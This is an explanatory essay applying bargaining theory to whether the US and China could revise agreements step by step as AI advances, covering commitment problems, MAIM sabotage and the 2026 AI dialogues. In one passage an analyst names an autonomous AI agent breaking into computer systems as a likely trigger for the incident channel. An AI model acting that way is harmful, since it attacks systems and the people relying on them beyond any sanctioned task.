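# Whether gradual AI progress lets rival states renegotiate agreements step by step

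## What it means to renegotiate as AI advances

Agreements between rival states tend to reflect how strong each side was at the time. If one side later grows stronger, it can ask for better terms, and the other has to concede, refuse or fight. Artificial intelligence (AI) could shift the balance in this way because it may improve a state's weapons, cyber operations, scientific research and economy, all within a few years. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, already treat AI as a contest.

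One hopeful argument assumes that AI capabilities grow gradually, meaning without sudden jumps, though perhaps still fast. No single month or year would then change the balance between rivals by much. A war over such a small change would leave both sides far worse off than adjusting their agreement. So the side that gained can ask for slightly better terms, the other can grant them, and they can do the same after the next advance. Rivals might get through many of these small adjustments even if they could not survive one large change.

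As AI advances, rival states could renegotiate a tariff deal, an arms treaty or an unwritten understanding about a disputed territory, since AI could change what each side can demand in all of these. They could also renegotiate a limit on AI itself, which is harder because the technology that upsets the agreement is also its subject.

### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

Michael Mazarr, who writes for the American research organisation RAND, comes closest to arguing that gradual AI progress lets rival states renegotiate step by step. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence (AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people do, or far better) to emerge from a thousand incremental steps. He also expects it to arrive earlier in some fields than in others, so that neither the United States nor China faces a moment when the other gains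 an absolute advantage. He thinks many of the gains will take years to become tangible because someone has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. He concludes that gradual emergence will reduce the danger of preventive action, which is war, sabotage or other coercion by a state that wants to stop a rival's rise.

His strategy consists of pledges not to attack the other side's AI programme, better intelligence about its progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, a society that can absorb the harm AI causes. He does not argue that states should revise their agreements after each advance. His argument supports the first half of the claim, that small shifts give little reason to attack. The second half, that small shifts let rivals keep their agreements up to date, needs a separate argument.

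Mazarr was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect much more conflict. Their 2025 report, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable a threatening AI project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Much of the disagreement is about whether any state will make a sudden bid for dominance. Someone who believes in gradual progress can agree that a rival would sabotage such a bid and still deny that one is coming.

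One of Mazarr's objections to MAIM also applies to renegotiation. He doubts that either government could reliably know how far the other had advanced, and he sees no obvious threshold at which to strike. Governments that cannot tell when to strike may also be unable to tell when to reopen an agreement or how much to change it. Mazarr also concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality. A government that comes to believe the advantage will arrive quickly and all at once may act on that belief, whatever the true pace. He thinks neither government believes this so far, because American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

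*AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises a different doubt, which is whether states would have enough time to renegotiate. It describes two ways war could start while AI is automating research. Either no peaceful arrangement remains that every side would want to keep, or one exists but leaders fail to reach it. The essay argues, fairly optimistically, that such an arrangement will exist, because AI's benefits are large enough that some division of wealth and power would be better than war for everyone. But it warns that events may move too fast for anyone to identify the arrangement, or that each side may hold out for the share it considers fair. A persistent slowdown would therefore help, though a temporary pause might do harm if progress is more explosive afterwards or if some states continue in secret. Renegotiating step by step therefore requires enough time between steps to negotiate, as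 well as small steps.

### Why rivals usually prefer a deal, and why deals fail

Suppose two former business partners dispute $100,000. A trial would cost each of them $10,000 in lawyers' fees, and the claimant has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. On average, a trial gives her $50,000 after costs and leaves him $30,000. Any settlement that pays her more than $50,000 and less than $70,000 is better for both than a trial.

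The parts of this story correspond to terms in the theory of war. The claimant's chance of winning stands for a state's power, and a *power shift* is a change in what each state could expect to gain by fighting or other coercion. The lawyers' fees stand for the *cost of war*, the fraction of everything at stake that fighting would destroy (here a fifth). The *bargaining surplus* is what the two sides save by not fighting and so can divide between them. A *round* is a period in which the two sides can revise their agreement once. The *rising state* is the one whose power is expected to grow, and its rival is the *declining state*.

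Now a new witness comes forward and raises the claimant's chance of winning to 65 per cent. Any settlement between $55,000 and $75,000 is better for both partners than a trial, so if they had already agreed on $60,000, they can keep that settlement. If the witness had raised her chance to 90 per cent, the range would be $80,000 to $100,000 and they would need a new settlement. They could still find one, because whatever the odds, a trial wastes money that the two could have shared.

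James Fearon, a political scientist, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states with this much to gain from a deal nevertheless fight. He gave two main reasons. (He considered another, that some prizes cannot be divided, and thought it less important.)

The first is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other cannot observe. Suppose the claimant has a letter that the defendant has never seen. She puts her chance of winning at 80 per cent and will take no less than $70,000. He knows only the public file, puts her chance at 40 per cent and will pay no more than $50,000. She could tell him about the letter, but a claimant without one would say the same. If she shows it to him, he can prepare an answer. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes the same problem for a state that believes it has a technological advantage but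 cannot use it on a small scale without letting its adversaries learn and respond. It predicts that faster technological change will increase both the amount of private information and its value.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. An agreement that both sides prefer to fighting can fail because one of them will later want to break it and cannot bind itself not to. Suppose everyone knows that the witness will appear next year and raise the claimant's chance of winning from 60 to 90 per cent, and that the claimant can then reopen the whole settlement. She will then accept no less than $80,000, so the defendant can count on keeping at most $20,000. A trial today leaves him $30,000 on average, so he goes to court, although both would have been better off if she could have made a binding promise to stay at $60,000.

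A court would enforce that promise between business partners, but the nearest substitute between states is the threat of retaliation. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that this threat loses its force if one state gets so far ahead that the others can no longer punish it.

The same example shows why gradual progress might help. If next year's witness is worth only 5 percentage points, the claimant will settle for as little as $55,000. The defendant could then keep up to $45,000, which is more than a trial offers him today, so a deal is possible even though the claimant cannot bind herself. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once the expected shift exceeds 20 points, the same share of the $100,000 that a trial would waste. Robert Powell, another political scientist, worked out the corresponding condition for states that bargain over many rounds.

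### Progress, lead and power

People who call AI progress gradual may mean any of three quantities. Absolute progress is the growth in what the best AI systems can do. A lead is the gap between one state's systems and another's. Power is what that lead would let the leading state gain by fighting or coercion. The bargaining argument is about power, but most charts of AI progress show absolute progress.

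If both states advance at the same speed, their capabilities can increase greatly while the lead stays the same. A government's decision can also change the lead. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres outside China. According to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (4 December 2026), the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. The article does not name the models or quantify the slowdown, so it is weak evidence of a large effect. It does illustrate how policy could change the lead within weeks, regardless of the trend in AI research.

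How much power a lead confers is more disputed. Mazarr thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater machine intelligence to bring proportionate results. If so, even a large lead would be worth less than it looks. But the last small step in capability could also bring nearly all of the shift in power, if it produced a technology that threatened a state's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Nuclear peace depends on each side having that ability, and *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that some states could have a reason to start a war before such a technology was ready.

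Governments' beliefs about who leads in AI also affect whether they will bargain at all. According to VOA, the American broadcaster, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations holds that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. A state in that position may prefer to wait for better terms. By contrast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions.

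### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held a first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and at its end each government published an account of the results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both the White House's account and the Chinese State Council's.

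The two passages match in substance. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, and neither limits what either country may build or use. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

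The governments also did not make clear what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. But he said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

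Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no content, timetable or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers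 few results* (2026).

The formal dialogue was a separate event, and UDN gave its date as 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November, still described it as due that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December 2026, it is not established whether the meeting took place or what came of it.

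Renegotiation requires a first agreement, and the United States and China have no binding limit on AI. They have a forum, an incident channel with no public definition of an incident, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

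The United States and China negotiate trade in rounds. They have extended a tariff truce until 10 January 2027, and their presidents met in May, September and November and are expected to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They therefore have many opportunities to revise an agreement. On AI, however, each government has been changing the terms on its own. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Anews reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

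### Questions for judging the claim

Whether renegotiation could keep pace with AI, once there is something to renegotiate, depends on the answers to these questions:

1. How large a power shift can one round of bargaining absorb before the declining state would rather fight?
2. If every single shift is small enough, can the whole series still give the declining state a reason to fight early?
3. Do concessions settle a dispute, or do they strengthen the rising state for its next demand until its rival has nothing left to give?
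4. Does smooth progress in AI capabilities produce smooth changes in power?
5. How much can a government find out about systems that its rival has built but not released?
6. What did American, Soviet and later Russian negotiators manage to adjust in their nuclear arms treaties, and why did the adjusting stop?
7. Can states write rules that they are able to update as quickly as AI changes?
8. Could they instead limit the rate of AI progress, so that each round brings only as much change as bargaining can handle?

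## How large a power shift one round of bargaining can absorb

The two business partners could settle as long as next year's witness would raise the claimant's chance of winning by no more than 20 points. Robert Powell looked for the equivalent limit between states, which bargain round after round and have no court to enforce their promises. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), he showed that peaceful bargaining must break down if the power shift in a single round is larger than the bargaining surplus, even when both sides know everything about each other. He found the same mechanism in existing models of coups, secessionist wars and political parties that lock in their policies before they lose office.

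### Deriving the limit

Two years later, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell applied the idea to two states that share something that yields benefits every round, such as a territory. If they fight, the war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits in that round and every later one, and the winner keeps the rest for good.

Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits in every round, and the rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today. The declining state then has a 60 per cent chance of getting the 80 per cent that survives. On average, fighting now gives it 48 per cent of the original benefits in each round, so it will reject any deal worth less than that.

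The rising state can offer the declining state all of this round's benefits, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in later rounds than it could then get by fighting. If its chance of winning is about to rise to 60 per cent, it could later get 48 per cent of the benefits by fighting (60 per cent of 80). That leaves up to 52 per cent for the declining state, which is more than it would get from a war today. If the chance is about to rise to 70 per cent, the rising state could get 56 per cent. That leaves at most 44 per cent for the declining state, which does better to fight at once. The break-even point is 65 per cent, a shift of 25 points.

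These figures leave out whatever the rising state concedes in the current round. The omission matters little if states are patient, because one round is then a tiny part of the future they care about. Powell measures patience with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a benefit that will be worth 1 in the next round. δ is close to 1 if states are patient or rounds are short.

In symbols, let p be the rising state's chance of winning now, Δ the amount by which it will grow before the next round, and d the cost of war. To the declining state, fighting now is worth

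(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ),

where dividing by 1 − δ adds up the same benefit over all rounds. Peace is worth at most

1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ),

which is all of this round's benefits plus everything later that the rising state could not secure by fighting. As δ approaches 1, fighting becomes the better choice whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d, or equivalently Δ > d / (1 − d).

The left side of the first inequality is the value of the shift, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. The limit is 25 points here, compared with 20 for the business partners, because war destroys 20 per cent of the prize. Each point of probability is a chance at only the remaining 80 per cent, so a shift of 25 points is worth 20 per cent of the whole. The partners' lawyers charged a fixed fee, which left the $100,000 intact. Powell's 2004 model treats the cost of war like those fees, so its limit is the sum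 of the two states' costs.

| Cost of war (d) | Largest shift in the probability of winning that one round can absorb |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 40% | about 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

Less patient states can absorb a somewhat larger shift, because they give more weight to the current round's payoff. With δ at 0.9, the limit in the example rises from 25 points to about 32.

### A shift below the limit can still cause war

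No deal can work if the power shift exceeds the limit. For a smaller shift, a deal can work if the declining state expects to receive enough of the bargaining surplus after power has shifted. The calculation above assumed that the declining state would receive all of that surplus.

In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell considers the opposite case, in which the rising state makes every offer and gives only what it must to prevent a war. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase from 40 to 50 per cent, well within the limit of 25 points. After the shift, the declining state would get only 40 per cent of the benefits in each round, since that is what it could then win by fighting, whereas a war today would give it 48 per cent.

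The rising state can compensate the declining state only out of the current round. If it concedes everything in that round, the declining state gets 52 points more than it would by fighting, but 8 points less in every later round. The concession is too small if the declining state values all later rounds together at more than six and a half times the current one.

Holding talks more often would not solve this problem. If the states met twice as often, each round would bring half the shift, but also half the benefits available to compensate the declining state. Giving that state some lasting influence over later offers would help more, because it could then expect to keep part of the surplus. Powell's 2006 article makes the general point that a state with more bargaining power can absorb a larger adverse shift.

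### Why a very costly war is hard to justify

If war would destroy half of what is at stake, the limit reaches 1, and no shift can exceed it because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. In practice, less destruction is enough to make war not worth starting. If the two states start evenly matched, the rising state's chance of winning can grow by at most 50 points, and a war that destroys a third of the stake is enough to rule out fighting.

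A full nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than that. By this reasoning, neither should deliberately start one over any advance in AI, however large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and that many policymakers will probably dismiss the danger as science fiction.

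But a government may take an action that only risks nuclear war. *Triple Risk* cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted such a risk, and argues that a state might do so again if it saw its rival gaining a decisive advantage. The calculation should count this risk at its expected cost. Suppose a government believes that a strike on the rival's data centres has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a war that would destroy 90 per cent of everything at stake. The expected cost is 4.5 per cent, so if the strike would otherwise achieve as much as winning a war, a shift of just under 5 points would be enough to justify it. Nuclear weapons therefore make gradual adjustment safer only to the extent that leaders think a limited attack would probably escalate.

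### How fast power usually shifts

If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, only a shift of more than 25 points in a single round rules out every peaceful deal. Powell doubted that differences in economic growth shift military power fast enough to cause war in this way, though he admitted that it is extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. (Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, argues that slow shifts can still cause war if they persist for long enough.)

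Powell concedes in the handbook chapter that the very large shift his condition requires "may seem substantively suspect". A state that suffers a setback can usually move resources from consumption to its armed forces to offset part of the loss.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. A round lasts as long as it takes the states to revise their agreement, so slow revision makes each shift larger. If power shifted by 6 points a year and each revision took five years, the shift per round would be 30 points. AI could also change the balance faster than economic growth does, because it might improve a state's weapons and cyber operations before it has much effect on the economy. Still, gradual progress seems unlikely to shift power by 25 points within a year.

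The chapter also points out that power can shift abruptly when a third party changes sides. A country that makes advanced chips, or the machines needed to produce them, could cause such a shift between two AI rivals by switching its support, even if AI was advancing smoothly.

Powell's mechanism has less evidence than its wide use might suggest. The strongest statistical support he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that held a legislature but expected to lose it were more likely to adopt procedures that made their policies hard to undo. He thinks this has limited relevance where institutions are weak, as they are between countries, and he leaves open how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict. Even if power has usually shifted slowly, that would suggest only that this danger was rare, not that rivals renegotiated successfully.

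### Which assumptions AI strains

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a government may gain from a war that harms its country, as Powell's 2006 article shows. For example, a government might have an even chance of staying in power, which victory in war would raise to 90 per cent. Whichever faction governs keeps nine-tenths of the country's share. The country has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake. The government would then need a deal that gives its country about 66 per cent of the stake to do as well as it would by fighting, but the rival will concede no more than 60 per cent. War follows even though the balance of power between the two countries has not shifted. AI complicates matters further because private companies build the most advanced systems, and their interests can differ from their government's.

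The argument also depends on both states knowing how strong they are and how strong they will become. This is very doubtful for AI, because governments and companies can keep a system's abilities secret. Better information would remove one cause of war but would not increase the power shift that one round of bargaining can absorb. Powell illustrates this with Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler.

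States could in principle bargain over a stake they cannot divide. Powell argues that if only one of them can have a disputed holy site, they could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result. Sole control of the first superintelligence would raise the same problem. Two governments could agree to share control or to let chance decide who builds the system, but each would have to trust the other to comply afterwards.

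The assumption that the states can make an offer in every round depends on how quickly AI can change their positions. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM (the proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them), argues that AI systems designing their successors could bring a decisive advantage within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time at months to years. Months might be enough to carry out sabotage that a government had already prepared, but would leave very little time to negotiate, approve and begin to verify a new agreement.

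Even when there is time to negotiate, doing so can be dangerous if the side that attacks first has an advantage. A state that makes an offer gives up the chance to strike first and lets its rival do so, which Powell treats as a power shift in itself. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake, bargaining fails once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it waits to be attacked. A cyber weapon that worked only against an unprepared enemy could create a gap like this, and slow progress in AI would not remove it.

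Powell also takes the shift as given. With AI, governments influence the shift through their spending, the chips they let companies export and the projects they permit. This could make a deal easier, because the rising state can offer to slow down and the declining state can try to catch up. But competition can become so expensive that war looks cheaper. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. If the United States had to maintain its superiority indefinitely, he wrote, the cost might "drive us to war" or into a form of dictatorship. In Powell's model of this problem, even without a power shift, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if their combined military spending in each round exceeds what war would destroy.

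Finally, the calculation assumes that the rising state will use all of its new power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States try to persuade its rivals that it would not. It suggests that they might refrain from preventive war if they were just more confident that America would not trample them. Suppose a declining state expects a shift of 30 points but thinks there is an even chance that its rival will not exploit it. Its expected loss is then 15 points, below the limit of 25. The reassurance is hard to make believable, because the rising state could change its mind once it was strong. *Demonstrating Restraint* claims only that the option is plausible enough to weigh against others.

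### Sabotage as a cheaper alternative to war

All these limits depend on the cost of war, and a declining state may have less costly ways to stop its rival. Dong Sun Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous* (2006) examines twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. It argues that war was likely when the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims at a quick victory, and unlikely when it planned to wear the enemy down by attrition. This pattern suggests that the expected cost matters, as Powell's condition would predict, though twelve cases are too few to exclude other explanations.

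Sabotage or a cyberattack on an AI project could cost far less than any of those wars. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base MAIM on the "relative ease" of such sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to be easy because data centres for the most advanced AI cost billions of dollars and are so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

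If they are right, the surplus that protects a gradual bargain could be very small. Suppose a state that carried out sabotage could expect to lose 1 per cent of the stake, including the risk of retaliation, and to achieve as much as it would by winning a war. A power shift of about 1 percentage point would then make sabotage worthwhile. The vulnerability that makes the threat of sabotage credible also tempts a state to carry it out over a modest advance.

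That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Suppose a rival's next system would reduce the declining state's yearly benefits by 10 per cent from then on, and sabotage would postpone the system by a year. Sabotage would spare the declining state one year of that loss, whereas a war that permanently ended the threat would spare it the loss every year. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile only if the state loses less by carrying it out than it gains from the delay, although it can repeat the sabotage.

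The declining state's choice also depends on how long it will be able to attack its rival's data centres. If they will be as easy to attack next year as they are now, it loses little by waiting and can keep bargaining. If the rival is about to protect them, the declining state will soon lose one of its means of coercion, which is a power shift even if AI capabilities have barely changed. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

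Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the programme, so it might as well carry on and hope to succeed. A rival that demands a complete halt offers the rising state nothing in return for giving in.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage need not apply to the whole programme. A rival could attach it to especially dangerous methods, above all fully autonomous AI research, and leave other development alone. It could begin with mild interventions and escalate only if the other state persisted. This answers the objection well, because a state that gives up one method still keeps most of its programme and has something to lose from sabotage. It is less convincing as a way to keep peace while ordinary AI progress continues. If the permitted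 methods also shift power, the declining state will still have to decide after each advance whether to accept new terms or use sabotage while it can. A promise from its rival never to exploit the advance would not settle the matter, because the rival cannot bind itself to keep it.

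## Adding up small shifts over the whole rise

If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, one round of bargaining can settle a power shift of 3 percentage points without war. But a declining state that expects ten such shifts expects to lose 30 points in all. It may prefer to fight at the start, while it is still strong, even though no single shift would be worth a war.

Powell's condition compares the current round with the next one, while Krainin reached his conclusion about slow but persistent shifts by comparing war today with the rising state's strength at any later date.

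### Two claims on the same benefits

Suppose the rising state has a one-in-three chance of winning today, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits in every round. The declining state could fight now and expect about 53 per cent of all future benefits (two-thirds of 80), so it will reject any deal worth less than that.

If the rising state's chance of winning will grow to 62 per cent within a few rounds, it can wait and then expect to get about 50 per cent of the benefits by fighting (62 per cent of 80). No deal can hold it to less, because it could break the deal once it was strong enough. The two states' claims add up to about 103 per cent of what there is to share, so no agreement can satisfy both, whether the rising state's chance grows in one jump or in ten steps.

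This sum is right only if the rise is quick. While the rising state waits, the declining state can have the benefits that its rival is not yet strong enough to claim. If the wait is long, those early benefits make up a large part of the total, because both states value a benefit less the later it arrives.

Krainin's condition allows for this. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning now and pₖ its chance k rounds from now. Fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ) to the declining state. To the rising state, waiting k rounds and then fighting is worth δᵏpₖ(1 − d) / (1 − δ) today, even if it receives nothing in the meantime. All the benefits together are worth 1 / (1 − δ). No peaceful outcome exists if the two claims add up to more than this total, which happens whenever, for some number of rounds k,

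δᵏpₖ > p + d / (1 − d).

When k is 1, this is Powell's condition for a single round. For fully patient states, δᵏ equals 1 and the condition becomes pₖ − p > d / (1 − d), so only the total shift matters. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake, the threshold is 25 points, and a 26-point rise in p rules out peace whether it takes one round or a hundred.

### How slow a dangerous rise can be

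Krainin's own example uses the same starting chance of one in three and the same cost of war, with a discount factor of 0.96 a year. The right-hand side of the condition is then about 0.58. An 82 per cent rise in the chance in one year, from 33 to about 61 per cent, meets the condition. So does growth of about 9 per cent a year for twelve years.

The second figure is rounded. At 9.2 per cent a year, the rising state's chance of winning reaches 96 per cent after twelve years, which is worth 0.587 after discounting and just exceeds the limit. Power shifts by at most about 8 points in any one of those years, far too little to rule out a deal by itself. But at this speed, the shifts together rule out a deal only if the rising state goes from probable loser to almost certain winner.

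The next example changes only the speed of the rise. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning grows from about 33 per cent to about 62 per cent in ten steps of 2 to 4 percentage points. The steps could take a year each or a month each.

| | Ten yearly steps | Ten monthly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after the last step | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Value today of a benefit worth 1 at that date | 0.66 | 0.97 |
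| The two multiplied together | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Level above which no deal is possible | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Does the rise meet the condition? | No | Yes |

The benefits that the states receive over ten years make up about a third of the value of the whole future, and the declining state can take most or all of them as compensation for its later losses. The benefits over ten months make up only about 3 per cent.

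More frequent talks would not change this. If the states divided the ten-year rise into 120 monthly steps, the last step would still come after ten years and the figure would still be 0.41. If they divided the ten-month rise into 300 daily steps, it would still be 0.60. A slower rise would help, and the ten-month rise would have to take about eighteen months instead to stay below the limit.

The hopeful argument about AI therefore depends on how quickly the steps add up, as well as on how small they are. Modest advances that together shifted power by nearly 30 points within a year would be about as dangerous as a single breakthrough of the same size. The same advances spread over several years would be safer, even if they arrived in fewer and larger steps.

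This result depends on how much war would destroy and how patient the states are. If war would destroy only 5 per cent of the stake, the limit falls to 0.39 and even the ten-year rise exceeds it. If war would destroy 40 per cent, no rise from one in three could meet the condition. Less patient governments have less reason to fight over the future, so with a discount factor of 0.8 a year, the ten monthly steps no longer meet the condition.

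### Why a rise below the limit can still end in war

Krainin's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. When a rise falls below the limit, some division of the benefits would satisfy both states, but they may not reach it. Krainin also shows that whether they do depends partly on who makes the offers.

If the declining state makes every offer in the example with ten yearly steps, it can keep all the benefits for ten years, because its rival's position is improving so fast that the rival would rather wait and get nothing in the meantime than fight. After that, the declining state has to give up about half the benefits. This is still much better for the declining state than a war today, so the states stay at peace.

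Now suppose the rising state makes every offer and concedes only enough to prevent a war. In the first year, it has to give up 94 per cent of that year's benefits. It has to concede more as the yearly shifts grow, and by the seventh year even all of that year's benefits are slightly too little. The declining state then fights, after six years of successful renegotiation.

Krainin also finds that a power shift may cause war only after some delay. So two governments that had adjusted their agreement after each of the last six AI advances would have some evidence that they could negotiate, but much weaker evidence that they could avoid war after the seventh.

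### Why Powell reached the opposite conclusion

In an earlier book, *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), Powell used a similar model and concluded that slow shifts end peacefully. The declining state makes a series of small concessions, each just large enough to prevent a war, and has no reason to fight unless power shifts too much in one round.

Part of the difference comes from how fast the rising state's prospects grow compared with how quickly it discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.96 a year, a chance of winning that grows by less than about 4 per cent a year can never meet Krainin's condition. Waiting is then worth less to the rising state than fighting now, so it needs some concession every year to stay at peace, and the declining state keeps everything else, as in Powell's case of small concessions. If the chance grows faster, the rising state will wait even if it receives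 nothing. The declining state then already has all the current benefits, and the rising state can give it nothing more to offset its expected losses, which can add up to more than the cost of a war.

Which case applies to AI depends on how much an advance shifts power between the rivals. AI capabilities are growing much faster than 4 per cent a year, but an advance that both sides share might not shift power at all.

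### A generous offer to stop the rise

*Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) changes Powell's model so that the rising state has to pay for new weapons in every round where it wants to grow stronger.

They found a second way for a long, slow rise to cause war. The rising state could fight now and save what it would otherwise spend on arms in later rounds, so the declining state has to compensate it for this spending as well as for its growing strength. Each payment for arms is small, but over enough rounds the payments add up to more than the cost of a war, and the declining state prefers to fight at once. This can happen even when power shifts too slowly to cause war in Powell's model.

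Under the same conditions, the declining state has another option, called a grand bargain. It offers the rising state more than the minimum needed to avoid war, and repeats the offer as long as the rising state does not arm. Both states gain because neither wastes resources on an arms build-up or a war. If the rising state takes the offer and arms anyway, the declining state goes to war. That threat is believable if a long series of further shifts would otherwise follow.

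Frendem and colleagues illustrate this with the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895, each to settle a particular dispute, and Russia kept expanding. Around 1900, new railways suggested that Russia could soon move far more troops towards India. Edward Grey, who later became foreign secretary, argued in 1902 that conceding one dispute at a time had become intolerable because it didn't win Britain Russia's friendship. He preferred to settle all the disputes together, while others who saw the same trend wanted war.

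The 1907 convention covered Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran. Russia agreed not to build railways in the British sphere of influence, and it later dropped its plan for a line from Tashkent to the Afghan border. But Japan had just defeated Russia, and Britain was worried about Germany, so the railways were only part of the reason for the deal. The Soviet government renounced the tsars' treaties in 1918, so we can't tell how long the settlement would otherwise have lasted.

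The statistical evidence is also thin. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) estimates how much power leaders expected their rivals to have in the future, since observed power is a poor guide to what leaders feared. Frendem and colleagues report that this measure predicts conflict but explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in it. They suggest that grand bargains may be one reason, because the same expectations can lead to either war or a lasting settlement.

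In a grand bargain over AI, the declining state would pay the rising state to stop developing AI, instead of the two renegotiating step by step. This would be harder to arrange than a limit on railways. In the model, the rising state saves money when it stops arming, but a country that stopped developing AI would lose medical, scientific and commercial benefits that have nothing to do with its rival. The declining state would have to compensate it for those losses too.

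Power might also keep shifting without any military effort, as companies build better AI for their customers. Frendem and colleagues find that a grand bargain can survive some growth of this kind, up to a limit that depends mainly on the cost of war. Beyond that limit, the states have to renegotiate, and if economic growth shifts power far enough in a short time, the bargain cannot hold at all.

### Paying the declining state in advance

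A rising state can hand over only what it has today, because its rival will not accept a promise of future gains. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang compare the rising state to a borrower that is solvent but short of cash. They ask whether the state could take out a loan and pay its rival at once.

In the paper's example, a state expects an even chance of winning a war after the shift, discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and would lose half of one year's benefits by fighting. Its future position is then worth about nine years' benefits today. If it could borrow against all of that, it could offer its rival roughly ten times as much as it could from the current year's benefits alone.

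Borrowing prevents some wars in the model, but not all. Lenders charge interest, and they charge more if the state might fail to grow stronger and be unable to repay. Among shifts in power with the same expected size, an unlikely but extreme one is therefore more dangerous than a likely, moderate one. The paper's example is a nuclear weapons programme. An attempt to build a far superior AI system could pose the same problem for lenders, while steady progress with predictable returns would be easier to finance.

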